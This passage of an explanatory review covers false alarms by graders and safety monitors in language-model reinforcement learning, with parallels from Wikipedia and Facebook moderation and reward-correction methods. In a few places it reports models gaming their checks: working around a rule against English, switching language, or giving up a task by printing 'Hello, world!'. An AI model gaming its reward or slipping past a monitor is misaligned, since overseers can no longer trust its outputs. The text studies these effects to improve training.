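| Hindi in Latin script | 22.9% | 19.9% | 0.03 |

The system flags harmless Hindi sentences almost as often as hateful ones, so a penalty based on its flags would teach a model almost nothing about Hindi hate speech. A developer who checked only false-alarm rates would conclude that Hindi is treated best, because its rate is the lowest.

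### One checker, three languages

Even a checker for numerical answers can treat languages differently. In *Multilingual Verifier Bias in RLVR*, Zhou, Jiang and Zhou (2026) had three models answer 80 school mathematics problems eight times each in English, Japanese and Chinese. They scored every answer with a strict checker that requires an exact match, and again with a trusted one that first converts numbers to a standard form. They treated the trusted checker's verdicts as correct and calculated the strict checker's false-alarm rate in each language. They define verifier language bias as the highest of these rates minus the lowest.

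| Model | English | Japanese | Chinese | Language bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 34.5% | 14.3% | 11.1% | 23.4 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 12.2% | 64.2% | 7.3% | 56.9 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 34.2% | 9.0% | 8.4% | 25.8 points |

The strict checker never accepted a wrong answer. It made 307 of the 308 Japanese rejections because Qwen3-8B had put its answer in angle brackets, writing <18> instead of 18. The other two models had their own formatting habits, mostly in English. A prepared set of test answers had not revealed the problem because the researchers had applied the same variations to every language. The bias fell to 1.8 points when they asked Qwen3-8B for a bare number on 20 other problems, and it disappeared after they trained the model to use that format.

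There is much less evidence about training. The researchers trained a model with GRPO and a rule-based checker, then tested it on 17 prompts with four answers each. Correct answers rose from 44 to 50 out of 68, and accuracy improved in all three languages. In Japanese it rose from 75% to 87.5%, a gain of only three correct answers. The strict checker wrongly scored a larger share of all answers in some languages than in others, and this gap widened from 41.7 to 50.0 percentage points. Some of that increase would have happened even if false-alarm rates had stayed constant, because a model that gets more answers right gives the checker more correct answers to reject.

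The test therefore does not show that the checker's bias made the model worse at Japanese. Showing that would require a second model trained with a fair checker, and far more prompts. The model is more likely to drop the brackets, provided some of its correct answers already lack them. A model might also change its language, as one did when its checker rejected English.

### What the remedies cost

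Researchers have tested remedies mainly by measuring the classifier's own errors, not by training a language model with the improved classifier.

Balanced training data gave the best results. When Kim and colleagues trained a filter only on standard English, its false-alarm rates for the other varieties differed from its rate for standard English by 11.5 points on average. Training on equal amounts of all six varieties eliminated the gap. The gap was below 0.2 points when 1% of the training data, or about 40 requests, came from the other varieties. At 0.5%, it was 5.2 points, and drawing the rare examples more often during training reduced it to 3.0. Real filters will probably need much more data. This filter's task was unusually easy, since it reached almost 100% accuracy on test requests from the same sources and translation process. Most of the effort lies in collecting natural, correctly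 labelled text from speakers of each dialect.

Another remedy is to correct the labels. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) tested this by using GPT-3 to translate tweets from African-American English into mainstream English. If a tweet was labelled toxic but a classifier judged its translation harmless, the researchers changed the label. This changed 12% of the toxic labels on these tweets. The retrained classifier's false-alarm rate on African-American English fell from 16.8% to 12.7%, while F1, a combined measure of precision and hit rate, fell from 92.3 to 91.6. Part of the drop in F1 may not be real, because the test labels have the same bias. But the researchers disagreed with 16% of a sample of the changes, so some abusive tweets were probably relabelled harmless. They warn against using automatic translation to relabel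 data in practice and recommend labellers who speak the dialect.

Methods that kept the biased labels were less effective at reducing false alarms on African-American English, and some lowered them on one kind of tweet but raised them on another. Training on only the easiest third of the tweets cut the false-alarm rate on harmless mentions of minorities from 10.2% to 5.9%, but raised it on African-American English to 19.5%. Another method, which made the classifier rely less on swear words, cut the rate on tweets with swearing from 64.7% to 43.7%, but raised it on mentions of minorities to 14.0% and lowered F1 to 85.6.

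Separate thresholds need no retraining, but they help only if the classifier can still tell harmful requests from harmless ones within the group. NSFW-T's J is the same for African-American and standard English, which suggests that the dialect mainly raises the scores, so a higher threshold might bring both error rates close to those for standard English. J is much lower for Chicano English, so a higher threshold would reduce false alarms mainly by letting more harmful requests through. As Sabadin and colleagues point out, this also takes protection away from the dialect's own speakers, who are often the targets of abuse. The system must also recognise the dialect before it can choose a threshold, and this step can be unreliable, as the errors Deas and colleagues found in their dialect classifier show.

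## What does content moderation show about learning from wrongful penalties?

People change what they post after an automatic system removes their work, sometimes for the better. Facebook users whose comments were deleted by a classifier had fewer comments removed afterward. On Wikipedia, well-meaning newcomers were less likely to stay if someone undid their first edits. Neither result separates wrongful removals from correct ones, so both are indirect evidence about false alarms.

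Platforms also have a feedback loop that doesn't depend on users changing their behaviour. If a company retrains its classifier on posts the classifier has already sorted, the classifier's old mistakes can become training labels.

### Newcomers on Wikipedia

Any Wikipedia editor can revert, or undo, another editor's change. In 2006, volunteers began running bots that revert vandalism automatically. They also built tools such as Huggle, which shows a person a queue of suspicious edits to accept or reject with one click.

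In *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (2012), Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues sampled 100 Wikipedia newcomers from each half-year between 2001 and 2011. Raters judged each person's first session of edits without seeing the date. Between early 2006 and early 2007, the share of good-faith newcomers who had an edit reverted in that session rose from 6.1% to 18.2%. The share who came back to edit two to six months later fell from 25.6% to 11.7%.

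The extra reverts can explain only a small part of that fall. They affected about 12 more newcomers in every 100, and at the 2006 rate about three of those 12 would have stayed. Even if all three left because of the revert, that would account for only about 3 points of the 13.9-point drop in retention.

Reverts still predicted who would leave. Among 1,708 good-faith newcomers, those who were reverted had 39% lower odds of staying. The odds were a further 88% lower if the reverter used an automatic tool, but the 95% confidence interval for that figure runs from 3% to 99%. A larger sample of 100,000 newcomers, including vandals, gives a more precise estimate of 49%. These are correlations, and the tools pick out suspicious edits, so the people they caught may have differed from other newcomers.

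Part of the reason may be that many newcomers got no reply when they asked about a revert. On Wikipedia, a reverted editor is expected to raise the matter on the article's discussion page. In 2010, experienced editors who had reverted by hand answered 56% of the newcomers who did so. Users of Twinkle, a tool that adds buttons to the ordinary web page, answered 53%, but Huggle users answered only 7% on average. The design of the tool therefore seems to matter more than automation itself. The major bots never answered, although 918 newcomers tried to start discussions after a program had reverted them.

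Many of these reverts were not false alarms. "Good faith" refers to the newcomer's intent, and the researchers had the impression that most of the rejected edits came from misunderstanding Wikipedia's norms. The nearest equivalent in model training is a penalty for an honest attempt that fails.

### Facebook comments near the deletion threshold

*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) has a stronger design. A Facebook classifier gives each comment a score between 0 and 1 for violence and incitement. Facebook hides a comment from the default view if it scores above one threshold, and deletes it and warns the commenter if it scores above a higher one. Comments just above and just below a threshold are nearly alike, so a sudden difference in what the commenters do next is probably due to the intervention.

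The score does not settle every case. User reports lead to some deletions below the threshold, and other systems spare some comments above it. The researchers therefore calculated

effect of deletion = (jump in later behaviour at the threshold) / (jump in the chance of deletion at the threshold)

For example, if crossing the threshold raised the chance of deletion by 50 percentage points and lowered later removals by 0.06 per user, the effect of a deletion would be 0.12 fewer later removals per user.

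The data covered 412 million comments by 1.3 million adults in the United States from June to August 2022. The table gives estimates and 95% confidence intervals for the effect of a deletion on people with no recent violations.

| Days after the deletion | Change in comments and posts | Change in number hidden or deleted |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | −4.6 (−6.0 to −3.1) | −0.12 (−0.15 to −0.08) |
| 14 | −5.7 (−9.3 to −2.2) | −0.14 (−0.20 to −0.09) |
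| 21 | −4.0 (−9.4 to 1.5) | −0.20 (−0.27 to −0.12) |
| 28 | −2.0 (−10.1 to 6.1) | −0.19 (−0.29 to −0.09) |

Users just below the threshold wrote on average 13 comments in the following week and had 0.23 of them hidden or deleted, so a deletion roughly halved later removals. The researchers conclude that deletion deterred people from breaking the rules but not from commenting.

Part of the improvement in the first week came from users writing less. Comments fell by about 35%, and removals per comment fell by about 24%. The figures are running totals, so most of the reduction over 28 days had already happened by day 7. The deterrent effect probably weakened after that, although the longer periods cover fewer users.

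Hiding a comment had no measurable effect, unlike deleting one. This may be because only deletion came with a warning, but the researchers note that hiding might work better at another threshold.

Deletion also improved short threads (20 or fewer earlier comments). Later removals fell by 0.95 per thread, from an average of 1.5 just below the threshold. Most of the removals avoided were of comments by other people, who saw no sign that Facebook had deleted anything. They probably behaved better because there was no provocation to answer, not because they feared a penalty.

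The study doesn't report how many of the deleted comments broke the rules. Its estimates therefore average the response to correct deletions with the response to wrongful ones, and the two responses might be quite different.

The penalized users also differed between the two sites. The Wikipedia newcomers were in their first session and had little reason to return, while Facebook users, who often have friends and a history on the site, resumed commenting within weeks.

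### Avoiding the filter

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues measured rule-breaking by counting Facebook's own interventions, so a user who learned to phrase threats in ways the classifier missed would count as improved, just like a user who stopped making threats.

People disguise words they expect a filter to catch. On TikTok and elsewhere, many write "unalive" for "kill" or "seggs" for "sex". "Unalive" can get both a discussion of suicide prevention and a threat past a filter, so the spread of such words is weak evidence of whether the filter was right. The arithmetic models adapted in much the same way when they found ways around a rule against English.

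Self-censorship is harder to measure because an unwritten post leaves no record. The fall in commenting after a deletion could come partly from people withholding harmless remarks for fear of another deletion, but it could equally come from annoyance or lost interest.

Evasion also depends on whether people can work out what triggers the filter. *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* (TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker, 2020) reports that the developers of Wikipedia's damage classifier think it very unlikely that many editors write their edits to get past it.

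### A flag changes the human verdict

That classifier, ORES, estimates the probability that an edit is damaging. If the score passes a threshold, Wikipedia's list of recent changes shows a coloured flag beside the edit, and a person decides whether to revert it. TeBlunthuis and colleagues compared edits just above and just below the thresholds on 23 language editions between January 2019 and March 2020. The table gives their estimates for English Wikipedia.

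| Label on the flag | Reverted just below the threshold | Reverted just above it |
|---|---|---|
| Maybe damaging | 5.5–5.8% | 16.8–17.7% |
| Likely damaging | 24.3–25.8% | 46.1–48.7% |
| Very likely damaging | 72.1–73.5% | 79.5–81% |

At the lowest threshold, the flag alone roughly tripled the chance of a revert for edits of nearly the same quality.

To see whether the extra reverts were unfair, the researchers measured the share of reverts that a third editor undid. At the "likely damaging" threshold, this share fell slightly for unregistered editors, from 3.08% to 2.81%. They found no such effect for registered editors without a profile page.

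They take the fall as evidence that flagging reduces false positives. But a share of reverts is a measure of precision, and says nothing directly about how many acceptable edits people lost. The flag also raised the share of unregistered editors' edits that somebody reverted, from 33.5% to 50.2%. Multiplying the two gives

below the threshold: 33.5% × 3.08% ≈ 1.0% of edits

above the threshold: 50.2% × 2.81% ≈ 1.4% of edits

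Disputed reverts therefore became about 37% more common per edit, even though each revert was slightly less likely to cause a dispute. Third editors may also have trusted the flag, in which case the number of disputes is lower than the number of mistakes.

The flags did make the treatment of registered and unregistered editors more even. Without a flag, people reverted unregistered editors' borderline edits about twice as often as registered editors' (33.5% against 15.5%). With the "likely damaging" flag, the rates were 50.2% and 44.5%.

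If Wikipedia retrained ORES using reverts as labels, edits just above the lowest threshold would appear about three times as likely to be damaging as those just below it, even though the flag caused most of the difference in reverts. ORES avoids much of this problem because volunteers label its training edits separately, in an interface that hides who made each edit. The training set also includes edits by established editors, which the developers assume to be harmless.

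### How a false alarm becomes a training label

Platforms that learn from their own removals face the selective-labels problem, in which the decision to remove a post affects whether people can check that decision. Readers can report an abusive post that the classifier wrongly leaves up, but they can't see a harmless post that it removes. The harmless post stays on record as a violation unless its author appeals or an auditor samples it.

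A platform can usually keep a copy of a removed post, so a person could still read it and correct the label. The obstacle is mostly the work of checking millions of posts. Courts face a harder problem when they set bail, because if a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody can find out whether that person would have offended if released.

Mistakes can persist even when users can appeal. Suppose users write 500 harmful posts and 10,000 acceptable ones each month. The classifier removes 450 of the harmful posts and 500 of the acceptable ones, so h is 90% and f is 5%. Authors win appeals for 10% of the wrongful removals. The platform labels the other removed posts as harmful, including 450 acceptable ones, and retrains the classifier.

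Suppose the new classifier still catches 450 harmful posts a month. It also repeats every false alarm whose label was not corrected, and wrongly removes one more similar post for every five of those. After the first month, 500 − 50 = 450 wrong labels remain, which lead to 450 × 1.2 = 540 false alarms in the second month. Appeals correct 54 of these, and the remaining 486 lead to about 486 × 1.2 = 583 false alarms in the third.

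| | Before retraining | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful posts removed | 450 | 450 | 450 |
| Acceptable posts removed | 500 | 540 | 583 |
| True precision | 47.4% | 45.5% | 43.6% |
| Precision if only successful appeals count as mistakes | 94.7% | 94.5% | 94.4% |
| Acceptable posts removed if people also recheck half of the remaining removals | 500 | 270 | 146 |

Most removals are wrong by the end of the first month, but precision calculated from the platform's own records stays at about 95% throughout. Rechecking half of the removals not overturned on appeal reverses the trend.

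If a is the share of wrong labels that the platform corrects and s is the share of extra lookalikes, each round multiplies the false alarms by (1 − a)(1 + s). With s = 20%, false alarms decline only if the platform corrects more than a sixth of the wrong labels. If s is zero, they decline only as fast as people correct them. This simple calculation leaves out what a real classifier learns from the acceptable posts it left up, which could shrink s or make it negative.

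Wrongful removals can change how people write, which can make a classifier's mistaken assumption more accurate. Suppose people use a slang phrase in 900 harmless posts and 100 abusive ones. The classifier often removes posts with the phrase, so the number of harmless posts using it falls by 80%, to 180, while the abusive users carry on. The share of posts with the phrase that are abusive rises from 10% to 36%. Treating the phrase as a warning sign is now more accurate, but only because the removals drove most harmless users away from it. The dialect bias described earlier could become entrenched in this way, although none of the studies here measured whether it does.

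### What platforms say about their mistakes

In January 2025, Meta announced that it would focus automatic enforcement on illegal and severe violations and rely more on users' reports for milder ones. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) repeats the estimate behind the change. In December 2024, the company was removing millions of pieces of content a day, and one or two in every ten removals may have been mistakes. The estimate excluded action against large-scale spam.

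Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reported that mistakes in the United States had fallen by more than 75% by August 2025. Social Media Today, a trade publication, pointed out that a company that removes far less content will make fewer mistakes. Even if the share of removals that were wrong had halved, from 20% to 10%, Meta would also have had to halve its removals to cut mistakes by 75%.

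Meta now also publishes its precision, which does not improve just because the company removes less. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that people relabel a sample of removed content. Two reviewers may judge the same item, with a third to settle disagreements. An audit like this can interrupt the retraining loop if the corrected labels reach the training data.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the first results, a precision of more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. It also put wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of all content posted. Both figures can be true because Meta removed less than 1% of all content, and no more than about a tenth of those removals were mistakes. Nightingale reported in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* that this amounted to more than 36.5 million mistakes on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram.

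In the next quarter, a bug briefly more than doubled the number of false positives, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). In the latest figures, from Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), precision was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026.

The accuracy of an audit depends on the accuracy of its labels. Meta attributed much of an apparent rise in nudity, violence and bullying in late 2025 to better training for the reviewers who label its samples. The company has also begun to use AI tools to measure how much violating content remains on its platforms. If it used similar models to remove posts and to audit the removals, both might make the same mistakes, and the audit would count those wrongful removals as correct.

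### Figures from the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to publish the accuracy of their automated systems. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compiles the figures for the second half of 2025. Most of them look excellent, but they can't all come from the same kind of test.

Let P be precision, h the hit rate (which the platforms call recall) and b the share of tested items that really broke the rules. The share of wrong decisions is then

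1 − accuracy = b × [(1 − h) + h(1 − P)/P]

and solving for b gives the last column of the table.

| Platform | Precision | Hit rate | Accuracy | Implied share of items that broke the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 96% | 52% | 100% | under 1% |
| Instagram | 97% | 73% | 100% | under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 98% | 87% | 99% | about 7% |
| Pinterest | 96% | 93% | 92% | about 75% |
| Snapchat | 94% | 95% | 84% | impossible |
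| TikTok | 97.6% | 93.8% | 91.8% | about 96% |
| X | 99.8% | 98.7% | 98.8% | about 75% |
| YouTube (excluding ads) | 86.4% | 0.15% | 98.9% | about 1% |

Snapchat's three figures cannot all come from the same items, because a precision of 94% and a hit rate of 95% would make accuracy at least 89%. TikTok's figures are consistent with each other only if nearly everything in the test broke the rules, which is far from true of ordinary posts.

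TikTok's hit rate may be an example of selective labels. Social Media Today reports that the company's automated systems acted on 93.8% of all violating content without human review, the same number as the hit rate. If both figures describe the same measurement, the total includes only violations that TikTok eventually found, so violations that everybody missed do not lower the hit rate.

Even a small error rate matters at TikTok's scale. TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them automatically (Drecksler, 2026, *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU*). If the precision was still 97.6%, about 2.3 million of those automatic removals were wrong.

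Outsiders can't check these numbers in the EU's public database of moderation decisions. The eight platforms sent it 630 million entries in the second half of 2025, but each entry describes the decision without including the post. The data are also unreliable. Excluding advertisements, YouTube reported 29.95 million removals and other actions that it took on its own initiative under its terms, but the database holds only 0.17 million of them. X marked nearly all of its entries as made without automation, even though the recorded decisions were almost instantaneous.

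### What appeals can correct

Since the EU's Digital Services Act took effect, users have appealed 165 million moderation decisions directly to the platforms, which reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

People can also take a dispute to an independent body. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers the year to March 2026. The centre overturned 52% of the nearly 600 removals where it could examine the content. The rate was 65% for content about restricted goods such as drugs and 48% for nudity. In about two-thirds of all its decisions on removals, the platform never supplied the content and the centre decided for the user by default, so those decisions are not evidence of whether the removals were right. The centre's decisions do not bind the platforms.

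A 52% overturn rate is compatible with a precision of 91%. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 90 of them wrongly. If 20% of the users whose posts were wrongly removed appeal, and 2% of the others do, reviewers receive 18 wrongful removals and about 18 correct ones, and they overturn about half. The other 72 mistakes stay in the data. Overturn rates are therefore a poor measure of the overall error rate, and a platform that relies on appeals will mainly correct mistakes made against people willing to complain.

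Obstacles to appealing make this worse. The European Commission has preliminarily found that Meta's system for challenging decisions does not comply with the Digital Services Act (DSA), according to the law firm Slaughter and May's note *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*.

### How far does the comparison with model training hold?

Platform users and models in training both shift towards what the classifier passes, whether or not it is right. But a user who receives a warning can read the rule, decide that the removal was a mistake and carry on as before, whereas a model receives only a number that doesn't show which part of its output triggered the monitor.

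A model in training cannot appeal a wrongful penalty, so the developer has to find the false alarms. It also cannot leave the way a user can leave a platform, and the closest it can come is to stop attempting the task. The heavily penalised coding models did this when they printed "Hello, world!", and a chat model does it when it refuses a harmless question.

When wrongful removals discourage a harmless habit on a platform, new users can reintroduce it. They arrive every day with habits that the classifier has not yet shaped, and each removal directly affects only one author. In training, every penalty changes the single model that produces all later outputs, so a harmless habit can disappear from that model with no newcomers to bring it back.

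The retraining loop does not arise if the monitor stays fixed during a run, but it can start if the developer later trains a new monitor or reward model on the old monitor's verdicts. TinyV avoided simply copying its rule checker's mistakes by using larger models to re-examine the answers the checker had rejected.

Developers are better placed than platforms to undo the damage from wrongful penalties. They can store every flagged rollout, have people check as many as their budget allows, and restart training from an earlier copy of the model. Wikipedia could not restore its community to an earlier state, and Halfaker and colleagues found that the retention of good-faith newcomers did not recover after 2007.

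## Can the learning algorithm correct for known error rates?

If a developer knows a grader's hit rate and false-alarm rate, the learning algorithm can replace each observed reward with an estimate that equals the true reward on average. This removes the bias that random errors cause, but the developer still can't tell which verdicts were wrong. In GRPO, a correction that uses the same rates for every output changes little except the size of the updates.

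### An unbiased reward

Wang, Liu and Li (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, brought this idea to reinforcement learning from earlier work on training classifiers with wrong labels. Suppose the true reward is 1 for a good output and 0 for a bad one, and the observed reward r is 1 if the grader accepts the output and 0 if it flags it. The miss rate is 1 − h, and the estimate is

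corrected reward = (r − (1 − h)) / J

The grader accepts a good output with probability 1 − f, so the corrected reward for good outputs averages ((1 − f) − (1 − h))/J. The numerator simplifies to h − f, which is J, so the average is 1. The grader accepts a bad output with probability 1 − h, so the corrected reward for bad outputs averages ((1 − h) − (1 − h))/J, which is 0.

If the grader flags 90% of bad outputs (h) and 5% of good ones (f), an accepted output receives a reward of (1 − 0.1)/0.85 ≈ 1.06, and a flagged one receives −0.1/0.85 ≈ −0.12. A good output that is wrongly flagged still receives −0.12. Accepted outputs receive slightly more than 1 to offset the lower reward in such cases, so the estimate is correct only on average.

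The correction raises the variance to f(1 − f)/J² for good outputs and h(1 − h)/J² for bad ones. Neither numerator can exceed 1/4, but a small J makes the variance very large.

| Grader | J | Accepted output earns | Flagged output earns | Standard deviation for good outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h = 90%, f = 5% | 0.85 | 1.06 | −0.12 | 0.26 |
| h = 70%, f = 40% | 0.30 | 2.33 | −1.00 | 1.63 |
| h = 60%, f = 50% | 0.10 | 6.00 | −4.00 | 5.00 |

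With the last grader, even the average over 100 good outputs has a standard error of 0.5. Wang and colleagues prove a matching result for Q-learning, an older algorithm that estimates the value of each possible action. Their upper limit on the number of samples it needs grows as 1/J², so it is about 11 times the limit for perfect rewards at J = 0.3 and 100 times at J = 0.1.

The method was tested on simple control tasks and Atari games with artificial noise added to the rewards. With PPO and error rates estimated during training, it raised average scores on five Atari games by 84.6% at a noise level of 10% and by 80.8% at 30%. It estimated the error rates by collecting many rewards for the same action in the same situation, treating the most common value as the true one, and counting the exceptions.

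Repeating a check can help estimate its error rates only if the errors vary from one observation to the next. A rule checker makes the same mistake every time it checks the same output, so repeating the check gives no new information. Developers of language models therefore need some other source of correct labels to estimate the rates.

### What GRPO cancels

The corrected reward is the observed reward multiplied by 1/J, plus a constant. GRPO removes the constant when it subtracts the group's mean. It then divides by the group's standard deviation, which the correction also multiplies by 1/J, so that factor cancels. If a grader accepts four of 16 rollouts, the accepted rollouts get an advantage of +1.73 and the rejected ones get −0.58, with or without the correction.

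The correction therefore has to come after this normalisation, or the algorithm has to divide by something other than the standard deviation. In Dr. GRPO, which does not divide by the standard deviation, the correction multiplies every advantage by 1/J. This restores the average reward gradient to the size it would have without monitor errors.

With uniform error rates, the correction only changes the step size. Accepted outputs still score above flagged ones, and the noise from the errors grows by the same factor as the useful signal. Common optimisers such as AdamW also rescale each step by the recent size of the gradients, which largely cancels a constant factor. The main remaining effect is that the correction reduces the relative weight of the KL penalty to J times its previous value. A developer could do much the same by lowering that weight directly.

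The correction matters more if J is negative. Rad and colleagues found that training with a grader whose J is negative ruins a model, but dividing by a negative J reverses the sign of every advantage, so a model could still learn from a grader known to be worse than chance. The correction also matters more if the error rates differ between prompts, because it then gives more weight to prompts on which the grader is less reliable.

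The most useful case for false-positive penalties is one where the rates differ between outputs for the same prompt. Take the earlier example of a monitor that flags 90% of cheats, 30% of honest programs with harmless tests and 3% of honest programs without them. It subtracts L = 3.0 points per flag. The same method gives

corrected deduction = L × (flag − f) / J

where "flag" is 1 for a flagged program and 0 otherwise. For programs with tests, J is 0.6, so a flagged program loses 3.0 × 0.7/0.6 = 3.5 points and an unflagged one gains 3.0 × 0.3/0.6 = 1.5. Honest programs with tests then average −0.3 × 3.5 + 0.7 × 1.5 = 0, while cheats with tests lose 3.0 on average. If programs without tests get the same treatment with their own rates, honest ones also average 0. The monitor makes as many false alarms as before, but they no longer push the policy to stop writing tests.

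GRPO's normalisation does not cancel this correction, because the deduction is only one part of the reward. But the method needs a separate false-alarm rate for every habit worth protecting, and it cannot work if the monitor flags every program with tests, because J is then zero and the formula divides by J. The experiments that follow used verifiers and reward models with a single pair of rates, so none of them tested this use.

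### Rates from a held-out set

El Mansouri and colleagues turned the scores of existing reward models into accept-or-reject verdicts and corrected the resulting rewards. To estimate the error rates, they set aside 20% of the training problems (about 1,494 for GSM8K). They left half of the reference answers intact and corrupted the rest by changing numbers or, for programs, adding bugs. They then counted how often the reward model rejected intact answers and accepted corrupted ones.

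The next table gives the final accuracy in per cent with Dr. GRPO on GSM8K and on APPS, a set of competitive programming problems.

| Task and reward model | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | J | Qwen3-0.6B, uncorrected → corrected | Llama-3.2-1B, uncorrected → corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 21.6% | 32.4% | 0.46 | 72.6 → 74.9 | 64.0 → 68.5 |
| GSM8K, AceMath-7B-RM | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 | 70.9 → 73.2 | 52.5 → 59.2 |
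| APPS, RM-Mistral-7B | 53.0% | 23.3% | 0.24 | 9.0 → 10.5 | 8.6 → 8.7 |

The correction helped in all six comparisons, by up to 6.7 points in mathematics and 1.5 in code. But AceMath had a higher J than the other mathematics reward model and still produced worse models, with or without the correction, so J alone did not determine how much the models learned.

The main weakness of the estimated error rates is probably that they come from reference answers and artificial mistakes, while the reward model has to judge the policy's own answers. The reward model may easily recognise a changed number but accept a plausible line of reasoning that goes wrong. Sampling error is probably a smaller problem. The researchers' formula guarantees, with 95% confidence, that the estimate of J is within about 0.11 of the true value, and the usual error is smaller.

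The correction also raised accuracy in the runs with flipped verdicts described earlier. On GSM8K, the gain was 0.7 to 8.0 points for Qwen3-0.6B and 3.6 to 15.5 points for Llama-3.2-1B. On MATH with J = 0.3, Qwen3-4B rose from 24.9% to 31.6%, still far below the 52.2% reached with clean rewards. The correction restored the average gradient but did not remove the noise in each update.

Some of the Llama results are better than the theory predicts. With J = 0.7, the corrected model reached 71.0%, while the model trained on clean rewards reached 65.7%. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as a form of regularisation. At J = 0.8, the correction only multiplied the advantages by 1.25, yet accuracy rose by 10.4 points, so single runs of this model may vary a lot. The paper reports no run with uncorrected rewards and a weaker KL penalty, which would show whether estimating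 the error rates has any benefit beyond changing the settings.

For ordinary GRPO, the method divides by an estimate of the standard deviation of the clean rewards. To get this estimate, it calculates the variance of the corrected rewards in the group and subtracts the part that the known error rates should have caused. With h = 70% and f = 40%, random errors shrink the average update to 30% of its clean size on problems that the model solves half the time, but to 13% on problems that it solves 95% of the time. The method aims to undo both reductions, so it increases the weight of the easy problems relative to the others as well as the overall step size.

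The estimate is unreliable for small groups, and the experiments used five rollouts per prompt. Using the table's rates for the first reward model, a group with four accepted answers out of five has an estimated clean variance of about −0.15. A variance cannot be negative, so the method substitutes a preset positive minimum. If that minimum were very small, the group's advantages would be very large.

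The gains in GRPO were between 2 and 3 points in three comparisons. The researchers also tried correcting the rewards without adjusting the standard deviation. By their algebra, this doesn't change the advantages, but the results differed from the uncorrected runs by −3.7, −0.3 and +0.8 points. Chance or an implementation detail explains the drops better than the missing adjustment does, although the researchers take them as proof that the adjustment is necessary. If chance or an implementation detail can move a score by 3.7 points, gains of 2 to 3 points are weak evidence that the correction helps.

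### Using only the false-alarm rate

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes two corrections. The backward correction estimates the true reward, as above, and needs both error rates. The forward correction reweights each output so that the average update points in the same direction as it would with error-free rewards, and it needs only the false-alarm rate.

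One way to get this property is to give accepted outputs a weight of f and flagged outputs a weight of −(1 − f). The averages are then

good outputs: (1 − f)·f − f·(1 − f) = 0

bad outputs: (1 − h)·f − h·(1 − f) = f − h = −J

Bad outputs therefore score below good ones on average whenever J is positive. The hit rate affects the size of the gap, but the developer doesn't need to know it to get the direction right. These weights are the ordinary rewards of 1 and 0 minus the constant 1 − f. GRPO would remove that constant when it subtracts the group mean, and Gupta and Joshi note that this is why Cai and colleagues apply both corrections after the normalisation.

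The forward correction doesn't divide by J, which helps when errors are frequent. In Cai and colleagues' experiments on mathematics, both corrections did better than uncorrected training, but models learned faster with the forward correction, and training remained stable under heavier noise.

The false-alarm rate is also easier to measure than the miss rate for a rule checker, which seldom accepts a wrong answer. Cai and colleagues estimate it during training by having a small language model recheck some of the checker's rejections. Gupta and Joshi put that share at about 10%.

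For example, suppose the checker accepts 400 answers and rejects 600. The small model re-examines 60 of the rejections and judges six correct, which suggests that about 60 of the 600 were wrongly rejected. If nearly all the accepted answers are right, there are about 460 correct answers in total, and f is 60/460, or 13%.

A single batch gives only a rough figure, since six out of 60 is compatible with a true share of about 5% to 20%. The small model's own mistakes add a bias that more batches won't remove. If it accepts 5% of the 540 answers that really are wrong, the estimate of f rises from 13% to about 18%.

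Xu and colleagues' TinyV uses a second model to re-examine every rejection. This requires about ten times as many checks, but it corrects the rewards of individual misjudged answers, whereas using an estimated error rate corrects rewards only on average. When false alarms concentrate on one format, correcting individual rewards removes the pressure against that format, as long as the second model recognises it.

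Cai and colleagues tested false alarms that depended on the answer's format. The model scored 31.2 with the forward correction and 20.4 without it. With real verifiers, the gain over the rule checker's reward was only 1.2 to 2.8 points. Gupta and Joshi, who report these figures, also describe damage outside mathematics. In the uncorrected runs, Llama-3.2-3B's score on ARC-Challenge, a science test, fell from 73.9 to 43.9.

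### When average rates mislead

Error rates measured before training can become outdated as the policy changes. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge without an answer key whose hit rate fell from 68% to 17% as the models it judged became stronger. If its false-alarm rate stayed at 10%, a correction based on the original rates would give bad outputs an average reward of 0.88 instead of 0, compared with 1 for good outputs. The hit rates were measured across different models, so the change within a single training run might be smaller.

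A correction that uses an outdated error rate can also reward the habit it was supposed to protect. In the example of harmless tests, suppose the policy learns to write tests that the monitor flags only 10% of the time, while the correction still assumes 30%. Honest programs with tests then gain −0.1 × 3.5 + 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.0 point on average, and the policy learns to add tests whether or not they are useful. Measuring the rate throughout training, as Cai and colleagues do, reduces this problem.

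Errors that depend on the question are harder to correct. A wrong reference answer makes J negative for its question, even if the average J is positive. A correction based on the average then strengthens an update that already points the wrong way.

Zhu and Kang tested the forward correction, which adjusts for known error rates, in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They used wrong reference answers taken from the model's own mistakes. With half of the references wrong, the correction did not consistently improve on ordinary GRPO, even though it was given the true error rates, which a developer would not normally know. Four other modified algorithms did no better, and all five scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO trained on clean data. On database questions with real human labelling errors, models trained with the forward correction scored 5.1 to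 16.3 points lower than models trained on corrected labels. For one 120-billion-parameter model, the correction was significantly worse than no correction.
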